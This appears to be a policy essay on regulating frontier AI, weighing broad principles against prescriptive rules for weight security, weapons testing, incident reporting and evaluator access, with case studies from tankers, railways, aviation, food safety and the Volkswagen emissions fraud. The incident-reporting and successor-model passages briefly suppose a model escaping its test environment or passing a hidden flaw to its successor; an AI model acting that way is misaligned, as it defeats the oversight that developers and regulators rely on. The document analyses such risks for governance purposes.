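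Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI systems, from cancer screening to social media feeds, so it needs some adjustment for frontier AI. Variety matters less under a frontier law, which covers only a few companies and a short list of severe risks. Rapid change matters at least as much, but it affects some duties more than others. A new training method may make a biology test unreliable without affecting a deadline for reporting a theft. The case for management-based regulation is therefore strong for testing but much weaker for reporting.

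The Regulatory Review essay also warns that companies may take their risk assessments seriously at first and later treat them as routine paperwork. A regulator who only checks that a plan exists would miss this decline. Someone has to read the plan and ask whether it still describes what the company does.

### Starting with principles and hardening them

Schuett and colleagues want the law to start by stating most duties as principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level. Regulators would turn these into more specific rules as good practices emerged. Schuett and colleagues would keep the duty on safety frameworks fairly abstract, but they think a statute could be at least as specific as the promises companies made in Seoul.

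This approach would still involve close oversight. Regulators would need powers to investigate developers and correct bad practices, and independent experts would test models and check whether companies followed their own policies. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues even consider placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. They also say that governments must urgently build their own expertise.

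Besides developers' greater expertise and mismatched incentives, they base this advice on the assumptions that frontier risks are changing and poorly understood and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that stricter rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

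The argument relies heavily on the claim that judging is easier than writing, which seems right up to a point. A reviewer may notice that a developer gave its model only one attempt at each question without knowing how many attempts would be ideal. But the reviewer still has to know that the number of attempts matters. Enacting a set of principles would cost Congress little, but the proposal wouldn't work without a much bigger budget for CAISI.

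Schuett and colleagues concede that the assumption about incentives could support either principles or rules. A company that puts profit ahead of safety may interpret a principle in whatever way costs it least, or it may obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Bad incentives support the case for outside checks more clearly than the case for either form of duty.

### Vague duties and late rules

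One objection to beginning with principles is that a vague duty favors the company that interprets it. Suppose the law requires adequate monitoring of suspicious accounts. A developer says the system its regulator wants would cost $80 million a year, though the true cost is $20 million. The regulator cannot easily check the figure, so it may settle for something weaker. If a fixed rule required the system, the developer would have to install it whatever the cost, and would gain nothing by exaggerating the cost after the rule took effect.

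Companies can also exaggerate while an agency is writing a rule, but that argument usually happens once, in public, where rivals and outside experts can dispute their claims. Under a broad duty, it may happen privately with each developer.

Careful drafting can reduce the problem. The statute could put the burden of proof on the developer to show that its precautions are adequate. It could also require the developer to explain its reading of the duty before release, so that it could not invent a convenient one after an accident. The regulator could publish its decisions, with trade secrets removed. Once it had found one developer's monitoring adequate and another's inadequate, the next developer would have a fairly good idea of what the duty required, and the broad duty would already have begun to work like a rule.

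Hardening may still come too late. Suppose each developer releases a much stronger model every six months. If regulators spend two years learning what works and another year writing a rule and defending it in court, six generations will have appeared by then, and the rule might suit the first better than the latest.

Fast progress is also a reason not to write the rules now, because it makes early rules go out of date. Schuett and colleagues give an example from training models to refuse harmful requests. Much of that work relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behavior internally might work better. A law requiring the older method would have made developers keep using it even if the newer one was safer.

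The objection is more convincing against a plan without a timetable. After passing a broad law, legislators may turn to other subjects, and companies will have little reason to remind them that they meant to add details later. A statute could deal with this by giving an agency 12 months to issue a minimum test and by specifying a crude default test that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline. It could also require certain security controls once a model passes a stated level of ability, until the regulator approves something better.

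Such defaults will sometimes be wrong. They make most sense where a wrong default would probably cause unnecessary delay or expense, and the mistake it prevents could kill many people. They make less sense where a crude rule could itself make models more dangerous, as a ban on a useful training method might.

### Five practices

For each duty, a drafter can put the theory into a short procedure:

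1. Ask whether developers do the task in similar ways, whether anyone knows how to do it well, and whether the answer will last until someone can revise the law. If so, prescribe the practice.
2. Otherwise, ask whether anyone can measure the result, or a close substitute, before harm occurs. If so, set a performance standard.
3. If neither works, require the developer to assess the risk, write a plan and follow it, and give an outsider the means to check.
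4. Compare the choice with the alternatives, considering how often the duty will apply and which mistakes would do the most damage.

Most safety practices turn out to have some parts that suit a prescriptive rule and others that do not.

| Practice | What the law can fix | What it should leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | A minimum set of established controls | Defenses against newer attacks |
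| Testing for weapons assistance | Risks to cover, timing and records | Choice of tests and ways to bring out abilities |
| Reporting incidents | Events, deadline, recipient and contents | Very little |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Length and depth of access | The evaluators' methods |
| Waiting before a new model helps build its successor | Minimum wait and covered uses | Much of the work done during the wait |

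**Securing model weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use the model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. A performance standard that only forbade theft would be hard to enforce, because a thief copies the weights and the developer may not notice. Schuett and colleagues put security duties in the middle of the range between principles and rules. Good security depends on the details of a company's systems, and researchers are still learning about attacks specific to AI. But there is plenty of established guidance on ordinary cybersecurity, and experts have written fairly prescriptive advice for AI.

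Security is also an exception to the usual claim that developers know best. National security agencies have long experience, some of it classified, with how foreign governments break into computer systems, and many AI companies do not. With their help, a regulator could require every developer to limit who can copy the model weights and to log each access. Each developer's own plan would have to cover newer threats. The law could also require a practice attack by hired experts, which would give a measurable result before a real theft attempt. Stopping the practice attack would be evidence of protection only against the methods the experts tried, so it should not replace the required controls.

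**Testing for weapons assistance.** The developer's knowledge matters more for this duty. Schuett and colleagues describe model evaluation as closer to an art than a science. A statute that required the hypothetical Pathogen Methods Test could easily become an example of the last row of the cost table, in which the law names a poor test from the start.

As with CAISI's own testing, a legislature can still decide which weapons the tests must cover, what records the developer must keep, and when it must test, such as before release and after any major update. These requirements do not depend on a particular test.

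Weapons testing is also a good candidate for more specific rules later. CAISI's evaluations have probably taught the government a good deal about testing since Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024. An agency could require every developer to run a shared test alongside its own. This would make it easier to compare models and harder for a company to make its model look safer by using a weak test. A good result on the shared test should not excuse a developer from looking further, because a test that suits one model may miss abilities in another.

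**Incident reporting** is the easiest of the five duties to prescribe. Schuett and colleagues say that governments already know fairly well what information they need, that collecting it is ordinary work for a regulator, and that companies may want to withhold it to protect their intellectual property. A duty to report "serious problems within a reasonable time" would let a developer decide that an embarrassing event was not serious. A rule could instead require developers to report to the regulator within 72 hours of any theft of model weights or any escape by a model from its test environment, and list what the report must contain.

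The duty would also apply often if it covered smaller incidents and near misses. With 200 reports a year and the costs from the testing example, a rule would cost $50 million and a broad duty $202 million. The main weakness of a list is that it may omit the most important incident because nobody thought of it. A short catch-all clause for other events that could cause similar harm would help, though it would bring back some vagueness.

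Coglianese and Crum favor a central, mandatory reporting system because it could reveal that apparently separate incidents have a common cause. The law can set a firm deadline for reporting to the regulator without setting one for publication. Companies have well-tested arrangements that reward outsiders for reporting ordinary software flaws, protect them from legal action and let them publish the flaws after a fixed time. The prospect of publication encourages the company to fix the flaw quickly. But Schuett and colleagues point out that some flaws in AI models have no known fix, so publishing them might mainly help attackers.

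**Admitting outside evaluators.** Schuett and colleagues would keep a general duty to do safety research abstract, but they think the law could say more about access for outside researchers and evaluators, because experts agree more about the first steps. A regulator can also easily check whether evaluators had the model for a required period, such as 30 days. Under a vague duty to "cooperate with independent experts", a developer might give them only two days with a heavily restricted version.

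A useful rule would set the minimum time evaluators get, require a version of the model without the usual refusals where they need one, and protect them from retaliation for reporting bad results. It should let evaluators choose their tests, for the same reason that it lets developers choose theirs. Evaluators know less than the company about how to bring out a particular model's abilities, so the rule could also make the company share what it has learned. But access adds a security risk, because each extra person who can reach the weights gives a thief another target. Evaluators can do much of their work without being able to copy the weights, so the law should give them only the access they need.

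One proposal would require developers to wait a fixed period, such as 60 days, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Without the wait, a model could pass on a hidden flaw or speed up development before anyone understands what it can do. Regulators may not see either problem until the successor exists, when a performance standard would come too late to prevent it.

A 60-day wait has advantages as a prescriptive rule because it is easy to measure and, unlike test questions, cannot leak into training data. But nobody has shown that 60 days is better than 30 or 120. The use that the law forbids is also hard to define. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in training code has arguably used it to build its successor. A broad ban would keep a company's engineers from using their best tool for much of their work, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

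A mistaken wait could also set a developer back considerably. If it finishes a new model every six months, 60 days is a third of the time between models. A management duty would be more flexible. The safety frameworks that Schuett and colleagues describe typically commit a company to pause if it cannot put the necessary safeguards in place, and the pause lasts as long as the problem does. But the company decides when the problem is over, while each extra day of the pause may help a competitor.

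Combining the two would probably work better than using either alone. The law could forbid the listed uses until the developer had completed its planned tests, an outside evaluator had reported, and a minimum number of days had passed. The minimum would remove most of the incentive to rush the tests. Because any number would be partly a guess, the regulator should be able to shorten or lengthen it, and should have to report to the legislature each year on what developers and evaluators found during the wait.

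## Safety practices written into statute in other industries

The US Congress has prescribed safety practices in law many times. Four of these laws, covering oil tankers, railroads, shipping containers and airline pilots, are old enough for us to see what followed. The questions for each are whether firms adopted the practice and whether adopting it made them safer.

### Double hulls for oil tankers

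In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. Under the provision now in the U.S. Code, a vessel that carries oil in bulk in American waters "shall be equipped with a double hull", meaning an outer and an inner hull with a space between them. Vessels under 5,000 gross tons could use another system if the government judged it just as effective, but larger vessels had no alternative.

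The duty applied to newly ordered ships almost at once and to existing ships in stages, according to their size and age. From 1995, single-hull tankers of 30,000 gross tons or more had to leave American waters at age 28, and from 2000 the age limit was 23. Nearly all remaining single-hull tankers had to leave by 2010, and ships with only a double bottom or double sides had to leave by 2015.

Shipowners complied, and many barge operators converted their fleets well before the deadlines, according to WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success*. It helped that the United States proposed a similar rule to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, within months of the Act. The agency's version took effect in 1993 for ships of all nations, so an owner could not escape the requirement for long by trading elsewhere. But until 2015, the Act exempted old tankers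 that unloaded at a deepwater port or into smaller vessels offshore. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), which the Act had called for, found that this exemption, combined with a concession in the international rules, had virtually cancelled the age limit for many of the largest single-hull ships.

The Act required double hulls but did not specify their design. The Coast Guard issued technical standards two years later, according to MarineLink. Few large double-hull tankers existed before 1990, and naval architects were working with design rules written for single hulls. Some of the new ships were poorly designed. More than half of the double-hull tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would spill about twice as much oil in an average accident as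 double-hull ships with tanks divided down the middle, and would do less well than old single-hull ships in the worst accidents. Four of the 19 double-hull designs it analyzed could become unstable while loading or unloading. All of these ships complied with the rules. The council wanted new design rules based on how much oil a ship would probably lose in an accident, which amounts to adding a performance standard to the prescribed practice.

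A double-hull tanker cost 9 to 17 percent more to build and 5 to 13 percent more to run. The council estimated the extra cost for the world fleet at about $30 billion over a 20-year life cycle, or 10 cents per barrel of oil carried. That is 0.5 to 1 percent of the delivered cost of the oil.

The safety effect is harder to establish, because spills fell before the double hulls arrived. American waters had no tanker or barge spill of more than a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, the first such gap since records began in 1973. But the Act did not require any single-hull ship to retire until 1995. The council thought the early improvement came mainly from better inspections and from owners' fear of the cost of a spill, which the Act had raised by increasing their liability.

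The council could not answer the question from the spill record, so it modeled how much oil 36 single-hull and double-hull tankers and barges would lose in a range of collisions and groundings. In the model, replacing a single-hull fleet with double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from such accidents and reduce the oil lost in them by two-thirds. Collisions and groundings had caused about 70 percent of spillage, so the total amount of oil spilled would fall by a little under half.

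A later study, *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008), used data on actual spills. It modeled the number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, controlling for oil traffic, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil. One variable, which switches on in 1991, is meant to capture the Act's liability and inspection measures, and another tracks the share of tankers with double hulls. In the annual model of spills above 10,000 gallons, the coefficient on the 1991 variable is −0.993. Because the model uses logarithms, this means there were 63 percent fewer spills after 1991 than there would otherwise have been (e^−0.993 ≈ 0.37). Double hulls brought a further significant reduction in all but one of the four models, the quarterly model of larger spills.

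These results are useful but not very reliable. A variable that marks the years from 1991 on also captures the effects of anything else that changed around then. The double-hull share covers tankers worldwide, while the spill data also include spills from American barges.

Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing individual accidents that the Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. Double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. The barge industry's trade association reports that barge spills have fallen by 99.6 percent since the Act. If double hulls reduce the size of barge spills by only 20 percent, most of that fall probably has other causes.

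Double hulls work, at least for tankers, but researchers dispute whether they were worth the money. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, estimated that the benefits in American waters would be only 20 percent of the costs. They calculated that the benefits would be less than half the costs even if double hulls stopped all spillage from collisions and groundings and every gallon did as much damage as the *Exxon Valdez* oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991) reported that an earlier National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs had put the double hull among the best values, but a design can be better value than the alternatives and still cost more than it saves.

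### Automatic braking for trains

In September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required major freight railroads, Amtrak and commuter railroads to install positive train control on many of their main routes by December 31, 2015. The statute defines this as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. Railroads could choose the equipment but could not propose a different safety measure.

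In a typical system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives signal and speed information by radio. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the engineer, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond. Each part was feasible in 2008, but it was difficult to make the system work across thousands of miles of track and on trains that run over other companies' lines.

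The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, warned in *Positive Train Control* (2013) that most railroads already expected to miss the deadline. According to SMART Union's *GAO issues PTC report urges flexibility*, GAO proposed extending the deadline, approving alternative technologies and provisionally certifying systems. Congress did not act for two years. GAO's 2015 follow-up, also titled *Positive Train Control*, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late and that three had no completion date.

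An attempt to extend the deadline stalled after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people. The railroads then warned that they would have to stop traffic on major routes, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*. Congress gave way in October, moving the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowing up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. According to a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing, Congress acted amid reports that no railroad could meet the original date.

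Progress remained slow. In early 2018, the technology was working on 45 percent of the track owned by freight railroads and 24 percent of the track owned by passenger railroads, according to Insurance Journal (2018). That September, three months before the deadline, GAO (2018) still could not tell how the Federal Railroad Administration would treat railroads that missed it without applying for an extension. The Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that the technology was running on all the required routes, five years after the original deadline.

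Accident investigators concluded that positive train control could have prevented fatal crashes in Washington State and South Carolina during the delay. This evidence is fairly strong, because investigators know how fast a train was going and what the system would have done. It is also the main evidence available. Investigators have attributed roughly 300 deaths over half a century to accidents of this type, or about six a year, and many of those deaths came in a few bad crashes. Several years with few deaths after 2020 would therefore be weak evidence that the system works.

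The low number of deaths is also why the law's value is disputed. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it expected the rule to cost around $10 billion or more over 20 years, about twenty times the safety benefits. The agency still had to issue the rule because Congress required it.

### Scanning every shipping container

A 2007 law to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations aimed to stop terrorists from hiding a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. It barred any container from entering the United States unless it had been scanned with both imaging equipment and a radiation detector at a foreign port before loading. The deadline was July 2012, but the secretary of homeland security could extend it for two years at a time if, for example, suitable equipment was not available or scanning would seriously slow trade.

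Trucknews' *CBP gets low marks for container scanning systems* quotes GAO's finding that no port in a pilot program scanned every container bound for the United States. Small ports scanned most of theirs, but the larger ones never sustained a rate above 5 percent. American officials could not order improvements because they have no legal power over hundreds of foreign ports. Biesecker reports further objections from abroad, including congestion, uncertainty over who would pay, and the prospect that other countries would demand the same scanning at American ports.

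GAO found that Customs and Border Protection, the agency responsible, had no plan to scan cargo at all ports and had not done the feasibility analysis that an earlier statute required. Lawmakers conceded in a report on the 2010 budget that the goal was not feasible for the time being, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. The Department of Homeland Security waived the scanning deadline in 2012. Three extensions moved it to July 2018, and GAO reported that the department still had not identified a workable way to comply.

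The Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated that compliance at the 121 busiest ports, which load 97 percent of the containers, would cost $12 billion to $22 billion over ten years, or $80 to $150 per container. Covering every port would cost about $10 billion more. The mandate's effect on safety can't be measured because nobody carried it out. Full compliance would still have been hard to evaluate, since terrorists had not smuggled in a nuclear weapon even before the law.

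Congress later passed a more modest version. In 2021 it told the same agency to write a plan for scanning all vehicles and freight trains at land border crossings by 2027, according to GAO. This law applies to places that the United States controls, and it requires a plan before results.

### 1,500 hours for airline pilots

In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which required copilots to hold the same certificate as captains. This normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Before the change, an airline could hire a pilot with as few as 250 hours, according to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025). The Act allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to count some academic training toward the total, and the agency set lower minimums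 for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses.

The rule took effect on time, in August 2013. Airlines could comply simply by not hiring people who lacked the certificate. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, but much of it fell on trainees, who had to fly up to 1,250 more hours, often as instructors, and on regional airlines, which traditionally hire new pilots.

The link between the rule and the crash is weak. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the Colgan first officer had 2,244 hours at the time of the accident, though she had fewer than 1,500 when the airline hired her. Investigators found that the probable cause was the captain's incorrect response to a stall warning, and captains already needed the certificate before the rule.

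ALPA (2026), the pilots' union, credits the rule with transforming airline safety. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years after the Colgan crash without another on that scale, until a collision over Washington in January 2025. But more than four of those years came before the rule took effect, and airlines and regulators made other safety changes in the same period. The union also has an interest in a rule that limits the supply of pilots.

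Because crashes are so rare, researchers have looked at training records instead. New pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer have often needed less extra training than those with more. Their schooling, rather than their lower hours, may explain this, since under the new rule most low-hour pilots come from the military or approved courses. *The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015) compared pilots hired by one regional airline before and after the rule, 232 in 2005–2008 and 184 in 2013–2014, but the supply of applicants may have changed between those years for reasons unrelated to the rule.

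A comparison with airlines outside the rule would be more convincing. Markiewicz's *Competitive Impact of the 1,500-Hour Rule on U.S. Airlines* uses Canadian and Mexican carriers for such a comparison, to study how many seats airlines offer. Crashes are too rare for the same method to work. The Air Current doubts that anyone will ever show a strong link between flying hours and accidents, but suggests that the rule may have had an indirect benefit by making pilots better able to resist commercial pressure from their employers.

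### Why the results differed

Firms adopted double hulls and the pilot minimum on time and train control five years late, but they never adopted universal scanning. The table compares the conditions that seem to explain these differences.

| Condition | Double hulls | Train control | Container scanning | Pilot hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the practice ready to use? | Mostly; the concept was simple but good designs were scarce | Partly; the components existed but did not yet work together | No, at large ports | Yes |
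| Could officials see compliance? | Yes, on each ship | Yes, on each route | Only with help from foreign ports | Yes, in each pilot's records |
| Was the deadline credible? | Yes | Not in 2015; more so by 2020 | No | Yes |
| Who could correct the rule? | The Coast Guard on design details; Congress on the rest | Congress, until it let the agency grant extensions | The department, but only by postponing | The aviation agency, within limits; Congress on the rest |

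The deadline may matter most, and its credibility depended on the consequences of missing it. A tanker owner who ignored the law lost access to American ports for one aging ship, while other ships kept delivering oil. An airline whose applicant was unqualified could hire someone else. Enforcing the scanning rule would have stopped most container imports, and enforcing the train control deadline in 2015 would have stopped much of the country's rail traffic. The railroads correctly expected that Congress would not accept this.

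A deadline is therefore easier to enforce if it applies to one ship, pilot or product at a time. When a whole industry has the same deadline, firms that miss it together are protected, because the government cannot punish them all without hurting the public. The 2015 law that extended the railroads' deadline improved on this by making the extra time depend on each railroad's own progress, so officials could in principle penalize a laggard without closing the network.

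Deadlines for agencies had less force. The Oil Pollution Act gave the Coast Guard 12 months to issue interim safety rules for single-hull tankers but set no consequence for missing the deadline. The main operating rules took effect in November 1996, more than five years late. The structural rule followed in January 1997 and required no changes to the ships, because the Coast Guard had found none that were both technically and economically feasible.

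Adoption also depended on whether the regulated firms controlled the practice. Shipowners order their own ships and airlines hire their own pilots, but a railroad needs equipment that works with neighboring railroads' systems. Importers under the container law had even less control, because they depended on foreign ports and governments that had little reason to cooperate.

Correction is more complicated, because the power to relax a rule can make the rule workable or leave it with little effect. The container law would have done great damage without its waiver, but once the department could renew the waiver every two years, it had little reason to look hard for a solution. The tanker law was better in one way, because it required studies of alternative designs and of its own effects while leaving the phase-out dates in place. It was weaker in another, because American law still requires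 a double hull on large tankers, while the international rules accept other designs that protect the sea at least as well. An owner with a better design could not use it in American waters.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that a practice is a good one. The pilot rule had a clear duty, an easy check and a firm deadline, yet its effect on safety is the least certain of the three practices that firms adopted. Flying hours appeal to legislatures because they are easy to count, but they are only a rough measure of a pilot's skill at recovering from a stall. The evidence for double hulls is better because engineers could work out how the hull would behave in a collision. This is a reason for an AI law to favor controls whose effect on an attack experts can trace, such as limits on who can copy model weights, over measures of effort, such as hours spent on testing.

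### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Three of the four laws followed a particular disaster, which makes their effects hard to judge. Congress tends to act after an unusually bad year, and the following years are likely to be better whatever it does. Each disaster also gave lawmakers a specific failure to prevent, though they sometimes misread it. Frontier AI has not had a comparable accident. The closest match to its situation is the container law, which was meant to prevent an attack that had never happened, and that law had the worst result of the four. However, one case is not much evidence, and the law's biggest difficulty was with foreign ports.

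Four well-known laws are not a fair sample of what Congress has prescribed, and none shows what a different kind of law would have achieved in the same industry. For example, a performance standard for oil loss might have produced better tankers than the double-hull rule, or it might have led to years of argument about how to measure it.

Tankers differ from AI most in how slowly the technology changes. A tanker works for 20 to 30 years, so a practice that Congress chose in 1990 still suited most of the fleet in 2010. The problem with undivided tanks emerged only after several years, but regulators still had time to fix the design rules before most of the new fleet was built. A similar flaw in a prescribed AI test could remain uncorrected until every model the test was meant to check had been replaced.

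Rapid replacement does make new requirements easier to phase in. The tanker law needed a 25-year timetable because old ships were expensive to scrap. An AI law could apply a new requirement to each model at its release and soon cover most models in use. The penalty would also be more credible than the one the railroads faced, because holding back an untested model would cost its developer money but let customers keep using the previous one.

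## Goal-based safety law in other industries

Many legislatures have let firms choose their safety methods, by requiring a plan or setting a limit. The best evidence on planning laws concerns toxic chemicals, because 14 American states required firms to plan how to use less of them and the other states did not.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts passed one of these laws in 1989. Residents of Woburn had blamed a cluster of childhood leukemia cases on toxic contamination, and by the late 1980s campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals. Industry negotiated a milder law instead (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Each firm had to trace toxic chemicals through its plant, plan how to use less of them, and get a state-authorized planner to certify the plan. Firms did not have to carry out their plans, so the law's results are fairly direct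 evidence of whether requiring managers to look for improvements helps.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the federal inventory of toxic releases to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared changes at plants in the 14 states with a planning duty with changes at plants elsewhere. This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a national recession or a new federal rule would affect both groups. Plants with a planning duty cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. In an earlier version of her work, she estimated that they cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar plants elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

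However, the states did not adopt these laws at random. A state with campaigners strong enough to win a planning law may also have put pressure on its factories in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. In addition, a pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another.

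The gains may not have lasted. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) cites Bennear's study among research suggesting that the effect of planning duties is hard to sustain. Planning can turn into paperwork, and firms may run out of easy improvements.

Some of the measures in a plan may do nothing. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9 to 16 percent in the year a plant carried it out. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. An official who only counted projects could therefore have given two plants equal credit when only one had reduced its pollution.

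Evidence on other efforts to improve environmental management is mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants. Plants that had adopted a management system because a customer insisted on it reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in other areas. Metal finishers in a voluntary federal program reduced pollution, but many of the reductions came before the program began.

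### Hazard plans in food plants

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made more than 700 people ill with *E. coli* and killed four children. Three years later, the Agriculture Department required every meat and poultry plant to write a hazard-control plan. A plant has to identify the steps at which germs could enter or survive in the food, set a limit for each step (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and keep records showing that it stays within them. Unlike the Massachusetts firms, these plants have to follow their plans.

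Before the rule, the department found *Salmonella* on about 20 percent of the broiler chickens it tested. The figure fell to about 9 percent by 2000 but rose to 16 percent in 2005. In 2006, the department said it would concentrate its testing on plants with poor results and publish more of what it found, and by 2009 the figure was about 7 percent. Plants had hazard plans throughout the rise and the second fall, so the plans cannot explain either change. Closer government attention is a more likely explanation for the second fall.

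These figures have two weaknesses. The department did not choose plants at random, so its test results are not representative of all American chicken. The 1996 rule also introduced a limit on *Salmonella*, so it is hard to separate the effect of the plans from that of a performance standard.

Data on human illness are even harder to interpret. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that infections with the most dangerous type of *E. coli* fell by 42 percent between 1996–98 and 2004, while *Salmonella* infections fell by only 8 percent. But people also catch both from foods that the rule did not cover, such as vegetables, and in 1994 the government had already begun treating ground beef containing that type of *E. coli* as unfit for sale. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that linked a similar rule for juice makers to fewer illnesses. Hazard plans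 have probably made food safer, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and put a metal cover over the opening. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas leaked out and exploded, and pipelines from other platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

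Britain already had detailed rules on offshore equipment. The Department of Energy, which enforced them, had inspected Piper Alpha the month before the platform exploded and missed serious faults in how the crew handed over unfinished maintenance work. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the inspection superficial. His 1990 report recommended that each operator submit a safety case for its installation and that the Health and Safety Executive, which Parliament had made responsible for workplace safety in 1974, take over as regulator. The new regulations came in 1992, and by November 1995 every existing installation needed a safety case that the agency had accepted.

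British waters have not had another platform fire on anything like that scale. This is encouraging but weak evidence. By 1988, Britain had produced oil and gas offshore for about 20 years and had one such disaster. If the true rate had stayed at one every 20 years, the chance of having no others in the 31 years since November 1995 would still be about 21 percent (e^−1.55 ≈ 0.21).

Leaks are more common than disasters, so they are more useful as evidence. The Health and Safety Executive counted 61 major and significant leaks of oil and gas in 2008/09, its lowest figure yet, but 85 the next year. Safety cases may have contributed to the earlier decline, but British oil production also fell steeply after 1999, which left less oil and gas to leak. No similar country kept its old rules, so there is nothing to compare Britain's record with.

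The effects of safety cases are also hard to separate from those of other changes. In 1989, Britain required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines, a prescriptive rule meant to stop pipelines from feeding a fire as they had on Piper Alpha. According to the National Academies, a performance standard requires lifeboat places for 150 percent of the people on an installation. The British system has always included specific requirements, though it is often described as the leading example of goal-based safety law.

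An accepted safety case also did not guarantee a well-kept platform. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which would have needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found many in poor physical condition.

### A 90 percent cut in car emissions

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set a target itself and left the engineering to carmakers. New cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress based the number on estimates of what public health required, and no production car could yet meet it.

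Carmakers responded with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns the pollutants into less harmful gases. Most new American cars had one by 1975. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed the deadlines, and Congress postponed them again. Carmakers reached the target for unburned fuel in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide soon afterward. Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide target in 1977, and new cars did not reach the original figure until the mid-1990s. As with the railroads, a whole industry faced the same deadline, and the government was unwilling to stop it from selling its products.

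Even so, this is probably the clearest success among the goal-based laws here. The government could measure each model's emissions before it went on sale. Carmakers had little reason to fit an expensive device that did nothing for the driver, so it is reasonable to credit the law with most of the change. Air quality is less direct evidence, since it also depends on factories and how much people drive, but American air became steadily cleaner while traffic grew a great deal.

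*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) calls this type of law technology-forcing, because it demands better performance than existing technology can deliver at an acceptable price. Firms are more likely to invest in finding a solution if the regulator has shown that it will enforce the standard. But a limit this strict may leave firms little choice of method. The National Academies point out that when the EPA cut one tailpipe limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to use the same kind of equipment. In the short run, this had much the same effect as prescribing the equipment, though the law still allowed a better method later.

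### Cars that recognized the test

The EPA tested emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put similar software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

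Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit group, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit, which regulators' own tests had not revealed. Volkswagen gave false technical explanations for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels.

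The evidence that Volkswagen cheated is very strong, since investigators compared the same models in the laboratory and on the road and the company admitted what it had done. One company's fraud is weak evidence of how common cheating is, but seven makers of truck engines settled similar charges with the American government in 1998.

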